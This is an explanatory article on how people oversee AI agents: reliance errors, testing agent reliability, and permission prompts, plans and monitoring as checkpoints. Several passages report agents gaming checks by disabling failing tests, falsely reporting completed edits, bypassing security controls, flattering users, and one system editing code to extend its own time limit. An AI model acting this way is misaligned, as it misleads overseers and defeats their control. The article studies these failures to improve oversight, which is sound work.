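# Overseeing delegated AI work: over-reliance, under-investment in oversight and micromanagement

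## What delegated AI work is, and three ways of overseeing it badly

Delegated AI work is any task that a person hands to an AI system together with discretion over how to do it. The system is usually an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Human oversight is everything people do to direct, check, stop or correct this work, before, during or after it. In high-risk fields such as medicine, an organisation may appoint someone to oversee the system, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. With agents, oversight is mostly left to the person who asked for the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a user who has to pursue a goal through the agent while also policing it.

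Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. A programmer tells a coding agent to fix the fault and turns to something else. The agent then has to decide many things the programmer never mentioned: which files to read, whether to repair the cause or only hide the symptom, whether to touch the live database, when to stop, and what to report. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. An instruction like "fix a piece of code" leaves the method open, so the user hands over discretion as well as labour.

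Work is also wrong if the agent reaches a tidy result by a method the person would have forbidden, or gives a false account of what it did. In the collection that Mittal and colleagues assembled, one user had asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests so that they would not run. Another user discovered that one of fifteen files was unchanged, although the agent had reported otherwise.

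Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described at least one failure of this kind, with 6,623 instances in total. Agents that kept running without making progress made up 15.4% of the instances, breaches of an explicit instruction 13.0%, false reports of actions 10.3%, and work outside the task 7.5%. These are shares of complaints, so they depend partly on what annoys people. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to how many of those users had encountered each one.

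### The accept/reject table

People can check such work at many points and in many ways, but each check ends with a person accepting or rejecting work that is either right or wrong.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's work is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI's work is wrong** | Over-reliance | Catch |

Over-reliance is accepting AI work that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting, redoing or overriding AI work that is right. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that a reviewer stops, so it uses only the bottom row. The false-alarm rate is the share of right items that the reviewer rejects, so it uses only the top row.

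*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI. About ten used essentially this table, and another ten used a finer one that also records what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. There is a good reason to record this. A person who accepts a right answer may have judged it well or may already have held the same opinion, and the four cells can't separate the two. But the finer table needs the person's own answer first, and a programmer who had already fixed the double charge would not have delegated the fix, so the coarse table is usually the only one that can be filled in for delegated work.

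Rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a community health worker who uses a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient still gets the usual care, whereas acting on an incorrect answer may lead her to give the wrong dose. The difference is smaller where the usual way of working is slow or poor, because rejecting correct answers then does more harm.

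Over-reliance is also the harder error to see. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, users tended to expect more trouble noticing the kinds of failure they rated more severe (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing, across 23 kinds). Bypassed security controls and consequential actions taken without asking were among the failures rated both severe and hard to notice. These ratings are impressions, and users who had experienced a failure rated it as milder and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible.

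### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 30 of which are harmful. Ana reviews them and rejects exactly those 30, while Ben rejects 30 at random. Since 3% of all the actions are harmful, about 3% of Ben's rejections will be too, so he stops about one harmful action (0.9 on average), lets about 29 through, and rejects about 29 harmless ones. About two times in five, he would stop no harmful actions at all. Both reviewers approve 97% of the actions, even though Ana's catch rate is 100% and Ben's is about 3%.

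The figure is real. A permission prompt is an agent's request that a person approve an action before the agent carries it out, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. Anthropic suspects that users approve out of habit, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Either explanation fits the figure, so telling an Ana from a Ben requires knowing which actions were harmful, for instance by planting one. In a test of this kind that Anthropic also published, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. Willison (2026) quotes this result in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's.

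A catch rate can mislead as badly if it stands alone. A reviewer who rejects all 1,000 actions catches every harmful one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the point about tests of checking skill, where counting only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". The remedy there is signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. With H for the catch rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into its position on a normal curve, the two quantities are:

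- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity (d′) is zero for a reviewer who can't tell good work from bad. The criterion falls as the reviewer becomes more willing to reject work. Ben's catch rate and false-alarm rate are both 3%, so his d′ is 0. Ana's catch rate of 100% and false-alarm rate of 0% would make her d′ infinite, but the usual correction (adding a half to each count and one to each total) brings it to about 5.4.

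*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when only the criterion moves. Five AI models reviewed recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error. Each recommendation and its evidence stayed fixed, while the accompanying account of the work varied in detail. The models caught over 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but the most affected model's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed. Judged only by its catch rate, that model would have looked like an excellent reviewer. Two of the five models barely changed. The evidence of each error was always visible to the models, so the study provides little evidence about errors that an agent conceals.

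### Who commits each failure

Over-reliance is an individual reviewer's behaviour with a particular piece of work, and the reviewer's feelings about AI are a poor guide to it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws on studies of both machines and human relationships, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that influences reliance but does not determine it, since workload, time and effort also play a part. They cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures (53.4%) than the others did (18.7%).

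Lee and See want people's trust in automation to match what it can do, which they call calibration. Too much trust leads to what Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 called misuse, or over-reliance on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, their term for neglecting automation, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. A reviewer needs more than trust that is calibrated on average. If an agent is right 97% of the time and the reviewer trusts every action to that same degree, the reviewer has no reason to stop any one of them. Lee and See therefore also want trust to change with the function and the moment.

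Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the person follows bad advice. For example, the programmer approves the agent's proposal to delete the duplicate payment records, and some of them turn out to be genuine. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem the system didn't flag, such as a broken refund page that the agent's report leaves out. Researchers first documented the bias in settings like aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it with AI too, including in medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is held responsible for the result.

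A reviewer can also over-rely with no bias at all, because she has ten minutes for a change that needs an hour. The ten minutes are somebody else's decision. Under-investment in oversight is an organisation's choice to provide less checking time, skill or authority than the possible losses justify. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that oversight never arises by accident: an organisation has to name the people, train them, and give them both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. Without that, they warn, the humans carry the responsibility and can't prevent the harm. (Someone who works alone with an agent makes the organisation's choice and the reviewer's choice both, which is one reason people confuse them.)

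Spending more on oversight isn't enough if nobody can do the overseer's job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator monitored it. Engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, yet they asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well. Bainbridge asked how a human whose judgement was too weak to make the decisions could judge which of them to accept. That question applies almost unchanged to AI agents. Bainbridge's best-known figure, a limit of about half an hour on effective visual attention to a source where very little happens, applies less well because it comes from studies of vigilance. Agents tend to cause the opposite problem, producing plans, commands and explanations faster than the user can review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

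Micromanagement is approving, instructing or intervening so often that the interruptions do more harm than the errors they prevent. Here the term refers to this balance rather than to a manager's personality, as it usually does. If each of the 1,000 prompts takes 20 seconds to review, Ana and Ben each spend about five and a half hours. If a harmful action takes an hour to undo, Ana's review saves 30 hours, while Ben's saves less than one and sends back 29 pieces of good work. The same number of interruptions is sensible for Ana and micromanagement for Ben. If a harmful action took a hundred hours to undo, even Ben's one catch would justify the time. A nervous manager may therefore be right to check everything, and even a relaxed manager's checks may waste time.

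Bainbridge reports an early case in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. The source was a conference talk, so the evidence is thin. Mittal and colleagues open with a similar modern complaint, from a user who supervised an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. The user blamed the agent for straying from the request. If so, the supervision may have been worth it and the mistake was delegating the task at all.

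### How one failure brings on another

The best-documented link between these failures is that micromanagement can lead to over-reliance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which reviewers check requests less carefully as the requests accumulate. Anthropic was introducing a replacement for those prompts, so it had a reason to stress their faults, but Mitchell and colleagues report the same pattern from other sources. Fatigue also makes the prompts less worthwhile, because they take as much time as before and stop fewer errors.

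Under-investment feeds both of the other failures. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for managers introducing automation without regard to its effect on human performance, and said that it could promote misuse and disuse among operators. An organisation can do this without cutting anyone's hours. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that when an organisation treats AI systems as authoritative, it signals that checking is unnecessary. Under-investment can also push people towards micromanagement. Anthropic describes the main safe alternative to constant approval prompts, a sealed-off environment in which the agent can do little damage, as laborious to maintain because each new capability needs configuring. If nobody funds that work, people are left approving actions one by one.

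False alarms cause the opposite problem, under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to alarms that designers had set without considering how rare the danger was. If an automated reviewer (a program that checks the agent's actions) checks the same 1,000 actions and flags 90% of the harmful ones and only 5% of the rest, it raises 27 true alarms and about 48 false ones. A person who learns that most alarms are false will start to dismiss them, including the true ones.

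Over-reliance can lead an organisation to spend less on oversight. Errors that nobody catches don't appear in the review figures, so whoever sets the budget can't tell a careless review from a faultless agent. The reviewers also get worse at reviewing. Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skills they no longer use, and suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents, though the evidence there is still early.

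People tend to add checks after they learn of an error they missed. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants who had experienced a failure mostly proposed new instructions or more manual verification. One had started reading every change before saving it, and another now required approval before the agent could expand a task. Each of these checks may well be worth the effort, but none of the participants had measured whether it was.

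## Estimating how far the AI can be trusted with a task

People who add checks after an error are usually guessing how reliable the AI is, but they can often measure it by giving the AI similar past work with known answers and counting its errors. Suppose the online shop wants an agent to decide its refund requests, about 5,000 a month. Its staff have already settled thousands of requests, so the shop can test the agent on those before letting it decide new ones.

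### Setting up the test

The shop should write down what counts as an error before it sees any results, because wrong answers are easy to excuse afterwards. Paying a refund that the shop's policy forbids is an error, and so is refusing one that the policy allows. The agent could also reach the right decision in an unacceptable way, for instance by reading a customer's private messages, or it could report a payment that it never made. A test that compares only the decisions will miss both faults, so someone has to check the agent's actions too.

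The test requests should be a random sample of ordinary ones, including the confusing and incomplete requests that staff would rather leave out. The agent should have the same instructions, tools and model version in the test as on the job. The old answers should also be rechecked, since a staff member's mistake can make a correct agent look wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent decides 100 test requests and gets them all right. If its true error rate is p, it has a chance of 1 − p of getting any one request right, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n independent requests right in a row. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run without errors would have only a 5% chance:

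(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 100 clean results it gives 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). At 5,000 requests a month, an error rate of 3% would mean about 150 wrong decisions. The agent may well be much better than that, but the test can't rule out a 3% error rate. At a true rate of 3%, the monthly count would also vary by chance and would sometimes pass 170, so 150 is not a ceiling for any particular month. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise a similar mistake, using the rule to cap the number of events in a future sample.

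Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. None of the published series that Eypasch examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. By the same rule, showing that the refund agent's error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without an error. If it makes one error in 100 requests, the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.7%.

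The rule assumes that the tester would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that they found none. If the person marking the refund test notices only half of the errors, 100 apparently clean results leave an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate. The test requests also have to be independent, because a hundred near-identical complaints about late parcels test the agent on roughly one problem.

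The rule also leaves out what the shop knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such knowledge is especially valuable when a test finds no errors, and that leaving it out to be cautious may backfire. Suppose the agent's previous version got 5 of 100 similar requests wrong. If the shop gives that record the same weight as the new test, a Bayesian calculation puts the upper bound near 4.5% instead of 3%. A better record could lower the bound. The hard part is deciding how much weight an old version's record deserves, which the calculation can't do.

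### Results by type of task and size of loss

A single error rate for all refunds gives a mistake over a $10 phone case the same weight as one over a $1,000 laptop. The 3/n rule also works on parts of a sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a drug safety paper, mentions using it separately for patients of different ages and genders. The table divides the 100 refund requests into parts, with invented figures, and uses the exact bound because 3/n is too rough for very small samples.

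| Size of refund | Requests a month | Tested, all correct | Upper bound on error rate | Errors a month at that rate | Assumed loss per error | Monthly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,500 | 70 | 4.2% | 147 | $30 | $4,400 |
| Medium | 1,250 | 25 | 11.3% | 141 | $200 | $28,200 |
| Large | 250 | 5 | 45.1% | 113 | $1,000 | $113,000 |

The agent made no errors at all, and yet the shop knows almost nothing about how it handles large refunds, where most of the possible loss lies. A random sample contains few of the rare cases, so the shop should test extra ones on purpose. Sixty clean results on large refunds would bring that bound down to about 5% and the possible loss to about $12,000 a month. (Adding up the three rows would overstate the risk, since the agent is unlikely to be at its upper bound in all of them at once.)

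### The consulting experiment

How hard a task looks is a poor guide to whether the AI can be trusted with it. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2023 experiment on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The researchers had each consultant do a task without AI, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training materials on how to use it.

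About half of the consultants (385) developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster, and received marks about 32% higher from human graders. (The 2023 working paper put the gain in quality at over 40%, a figure still in circulation.)

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet they received seemed complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% gave the right recommendation. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with both GPT-4 and the training materials, 60% did, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the advice written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when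 it was wrong.

Both kinds of work were familiar to the consultants and designed to be about equally complex. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. The researchers knew which side the brand task was on because they had tried both sets of tasks on GPT-4 several times beforehand. The consultants had only their own judgement, and on that task they did worse with the tool than they would have without it. This is a good reason to test an AI on a task beforehand, and not to treat a polished answer as a sign of a correct one.

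The experiment is a poor guide to current AI. It had only one task that GPT-4 was expected to fail, and the researchers had picked it for that reason. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that finding such a task wasn't easy. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time, but newer models have overtaken it. The researchers expect new models to become able to do tasks that earlier ones couldn't, so the 60% and the 70.6% are not a reliable basis for predicting how an agent would do on a similar case today.

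### Losing trust after a visible error

People can also become too suspicious. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants predicted either the success of business students or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. The participants' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for passengers. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or a human's (usually their own).

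In four of the studies, participants who had first seen how the model's predictions turned out were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had also seen a human's results, which were usually worse than the model's. Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered their confidence in the human in only one. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one common explanation, which is that people expect machines to be perfect and so take any error as proof that the whole system is inadequate.

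Later research makes this look less like a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with the 2015 studies, in which participants who hadn't seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in the human. Logg and colleagues accept that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and often comes from the way researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call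 for personal treatment.

Most of this work concerns forecasts and recommendations, but *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied reliance on a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for a chance to use it and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

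So people didn't abandon the tool, and they may even have reacted too little. The chance is worth $0.45 with a tool that works nine times in ten and $0.25 with one that works half the time. That is a drop of $0.20, but bids fell by only $0.06. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own prompts and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. They also couldn't choose a human instead, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive humans more easily.

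How much an error should matter depends on its cause. If the refund agent makes one isolated error in 100 requests, the shop should raise its upper bound on the agent's error rate from 3% to 4.7%, which is little reason to stop using the agent. But if the agent ignored the refund limit because the customer wrote in French, it will probably do so again, and the shop should stop giving it French requests until more of them have been tested. People may be calmer about such errors if they can correct them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly, although their adjustments can also do harm.

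### What experienced users remember

Where nobody has run a test, an organisation may ask its experienced users how well the AI has performed. The study by Mittal and colleagues suggests that their memories will leave out a lot. The study drew its catalogue of failures, MANDATE, from the 163,487 Reddit posts. The researchers started with 120 posts that described a failure, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, until it found no more. The final catalogue lists 23 kinds, including false reports of work done, departures from an approved plan, and flattery.

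The researchers then asked their 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure in how an agent had handled a task, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Each user next read short scenarios for five of the kinds and said which they had experienced. At least one user had experienced each of the 23 kinds. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across all 23 kinds, how often users recalled a failure was unrelated to how often they recognised it.

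Even when users are shown a list of failures, they can recognise only the ones they noticed at the time. They reported more experience of the failures they found easy to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46). For example, 15 of 17 users had seen an agent agree with them against the evidence, while 5 had seen one bypass a security control. Users rated bypassed controls as the most severe failure, at 4.24 out of 5, but also expected them to be hard to notice, so agents may bypass controls more often than users know. A manager who asks staff what has gone wrong should at least give them a list of possible failures, and should check the agent's logs for the ones that staff wouldn't see.

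Both samples have limits. The Reddit posts favour failures that annoy people. They also came from eight communities, mostly about coding or running AI models, and two of those supplied 57% of the posts. In a check against 95 posts that people had labelled, about 95% of the failures flagged by the counting program were real, but it missed about a third of the real failures. The 73 users all used agents often, two thirds were aged 25 to 34, and most were software engineers or researchers. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so a figure like 5 out of 17 could easily have been 3 or 8 with different participants.

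### When people's corrections hide the AI's errors

An organisation that already uses an agent can't judge the agent's reliability from final results alone if people correct its work before it goes out, because those results reflect both the agent's work and the corrections. Suppose the refund agent handles 5,000 requests a month and gets 10% wrong, and staff catch 80% of those errors. Only 2% of customers receive a wrong decision, or 100 a month, so the shop may conclude that the agent is 98% reliable and no longer needs checking. Without the staff, the number of wrong decisions would rise to 500 a month.

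Users who correct an agent may not notice how much work they did. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, and another discarded an overcomplicated design. Both rated the failure at or near the bottom of the severity scale and were willing to delegate again. The simplest remedy is to save the agent's first answer before anyone edits it and compare it with the correct answer. Comparing it only with the final version can make the agent look worse than it is, because people sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

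### New tasks, new models and live use

Good results on refunds are weak evidence that the agent can handle other tasks, such as disputes with suppliers. Anthis and colleagues note that people who have seen an AI do one task often can't predict how it will do on another. Before giving the agent those disputes, the shop should test it on ones that staff have already settled.

A measurement also goes out of date. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reported failures in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026, while reports of agents running on without progress or wasting resources grew. The researchers suspect that models got better at following instructions and users responded by giving them bigger tasks. If so, an old error rate no longer described either the agents or their work. The shop can keep its test requests and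 rerun them whenever the model, the instructions or the kind of request changes. It can also add new requests as staff settle them, and loosen its checks gradually as the results come in.

An AI system can pass its tests and still fail in live use. In an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release said that, in the previous year, at least one system had passed and then caused a failure that affected customers (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The figure counts organisations rather than systems, so it doesn't measure how often tests miss faults.

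In the same surveys, 75% of July respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or were building towards it within a year. In August the share was 56%, with 32% already allowing it for certain low-risk agents or changes and 24% still preparing. The fall may reflect who answered more than any loss of trust in agents or change in how companies use them. The August survey had only 140 respondents, and VentureBeat drew the two different groups from readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped among these people, from 88% to 61%.

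## Choosing the points at which people check the work

After testing an agent on past cases to estimate how often it will go wrong, someone has to decide when to check its work. There are six points at which a person can do this. Before the agent starts, they can limit what it is able to do and agree a plan with it. While it works, they can approve its actions one at a time, or watch and interrupt. Afterwards, they can review the finished work and, later still, audit a record. Early checks can prevent mistakes, but the person has to guess what the agent will do. Later there is more to examine, but the agent may already have paid refunds and sent emails.

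Research on how people use chances to check an agent's work is recent and mostly about programmers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits, planned with the agent, reviewed its results and, much less often, watched it work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks.

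### Limits set in advance

Before handing over any work, a person can decide which files, tools and data the agent can reach, cap its spending, and write standing instructions for every task. The online shop's programmer could give the agent a copy of the payments database and withhold the password to the live one. At this point there is nothing to undo, but the person sees only settings and has to imagine what could go wrong. One developer in the Microsoft interviews kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another called the file of standing instructions the most important asset and kept revising it, while a third had hardly touched the default settings.

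A technical limit is stronger than an instruction. An agent that has the password to the live database can change the database even if told not to, so withholding the password is more reliable. Even a technical limit fails if the agent can edit it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

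Limits take work to set up, and people loosen the ones that get in their way. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Whoever is responsible for oversight should therefore check the settings people use as well as the ones the organisation chose.

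Those settings may depend more on the person than on the risk. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. Most of the rest could be noise or developers varying their approach from one kind of work to another. The researchers suggest that teams agree on permissions together. Agents can still make mistakes within good limits. For example, an agent confined to a copy of the database can still pick out the wrong payments.

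### A plan agreed with the agent

The person can next ask the agent how it intends to do the task and correct the plan before any work begins, when fixing a misunderstanding takes only a sentence. One of the Microsoft interviewees had learned not to leave agents entirely alone, because a problem can have thousands of solutions and an agent may choose one for part of a project and a different one hours later. Planning also lets the developer split a task into pieces small enough to test separately.

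Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's framework for machines such as autopilots, in which the supervisor plans the work and then translates the plan into commands. With coding agents, those stages had merged because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the instruction. The researchers also studied 102 Reddit threads, in which developers described putting more effort into the plan to save effort later. Some listed the files an agent could change and the things it had to leave alone. One said that good plans let agents run for days without interruption. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody compared errors in well-planned work with errors in other work.

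Planning takes time, and it is hard to know how much detail to include. A developer in the Microsoft interviews gave the example of a program for a journey with a stop on the way. Given a brief plan, an agent may write a program for exactly that route, without the setting the developer wanted for how long to stop. Too much detail can also be a problem. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary analyses. (Passi also took part in the Microsoft study, so the two studies aren't wholly independent.) In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse request than with a detailed one, but the detailed one cost more to run. The team's supervisor also worried that a very detailed request would "smuggle a solution" into the task, meaning the scientists would have done the hard part themselves.

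People can rely too much on the plan by treating it as a description of what the agent did. Several of the Microsoft interviewees did this when they reviewed finished work. One looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, describes approval of a plan as permission for a bounded proposal, not certification of the plan or a prediction of the code. It recommends that the software ask for approval again whenever the plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

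### Approval of single actions

A permission prompt shows the person one exact command just before it runs. For an irreversible action, such as a payment, this is the last chance to prevent a mistake. But the person has to predict what the command will do, and the prompt may not help much. If the command deletes all payments marked as duplicates, the person can't tell from the prompt whether there are 400 of them or 40,000, or whether the agent marked the right ones. Every prompt also makes the agent wait and interrupts the person.

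Approval before risky actions was the most common safeguard in the survey by Wu and colleagues, and 63% of developers said they required approval or a warning. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. For each type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. The overall figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be chance. This is a concern partly because an action can do harm without leaving any trace in the code. Even a perfect code review will miss an agent reading a file of passwords and sending it somewhere.

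The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. But developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they used no more safeguards than the others. The people who delegate the most may therefore be the least likely to examine a prompt before approving it. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check, and they recommend that prompts preview what an action will change.

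Many users no longer see most of these prompts. Since August 2026, an automated reviewer has decided on individual actions by default for new Claude Code sessions on most non-enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A person who wants to check a particular action has to arrange to be asked about it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

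### Why users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Users therefore don't simply agree to everything, and how often they object can differ greatly between two points in the same product. These rates don't establish that people read the plans and approve the prompts without reading them.

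These figures don't show that users examine plans more carefully. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can answer a plan with "Keep planning", which sends their feedback to the agent for another round. If Anthropic counts that answer as a rejection, the 39% includes people who liked the plan and wanted one more detail in it. Most permission prompts, by contrast, probably concern routine commands that give users little to object to.

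A plan also contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions, wherever they appear, and rejects a plan if it contains even one objectionable decision. For a plan with 16 independent decisions, the chance of rejection is:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the same degree of scrutiny could produce both figures. This is only one possible explanation, because real decisions aren't independent and nobody has counted how many a typical plan contains. Neither rate shows whether users rejected the right things, just as a 97% approval rate couldn't distinguish Ana from Ben. The figures are still a reason to raise questions about intent at the planning stage, where people evidently have more to say and changes take little work.

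### Watching and interrupting

Someone who watches an agent sees its commands, its changes to files and often its own account of its reasoning, and can stop whatever hasn't happened yet. But they have to keep watching for as long as the agent runs, and few of the Microsoft interviewees did. The others relied on hints such as an unusually long run. Stopping an agent could also mean losing its work. One developer found that a new instruction rarely got the agent back on track, so it was better to stop, rewrite the request and start again.

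In the survey by Wu and colleagues a year later, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rare, or people may miss them.

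Park and colleagues found that the developers they studied distinguished between monitoring an agent and waiting for it. While waiting, they planned other tasks, supervised other agents or watched YouTube, and some switched between monitoring and waiting during a single run. This is a reasonable use of time as long as everyone knows when the person isn't monitoring. If an organisation counts someone as monitoring when they are only waiting, a dangerous step could go unchecked.

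Watching works better if the person knows what to look for. In the biology laboratory, one task was to label the moments when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the researcher plots the position of both front legs, one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something is wrong with the data, and a glance is enough to notice. The same plot can miss a smaller error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and another, MATLAB, numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The plot will still look plausible. (The laboratory examined its agents' work after each run, so the example shows what a useful signal looks like and not how well live monitoring works.)

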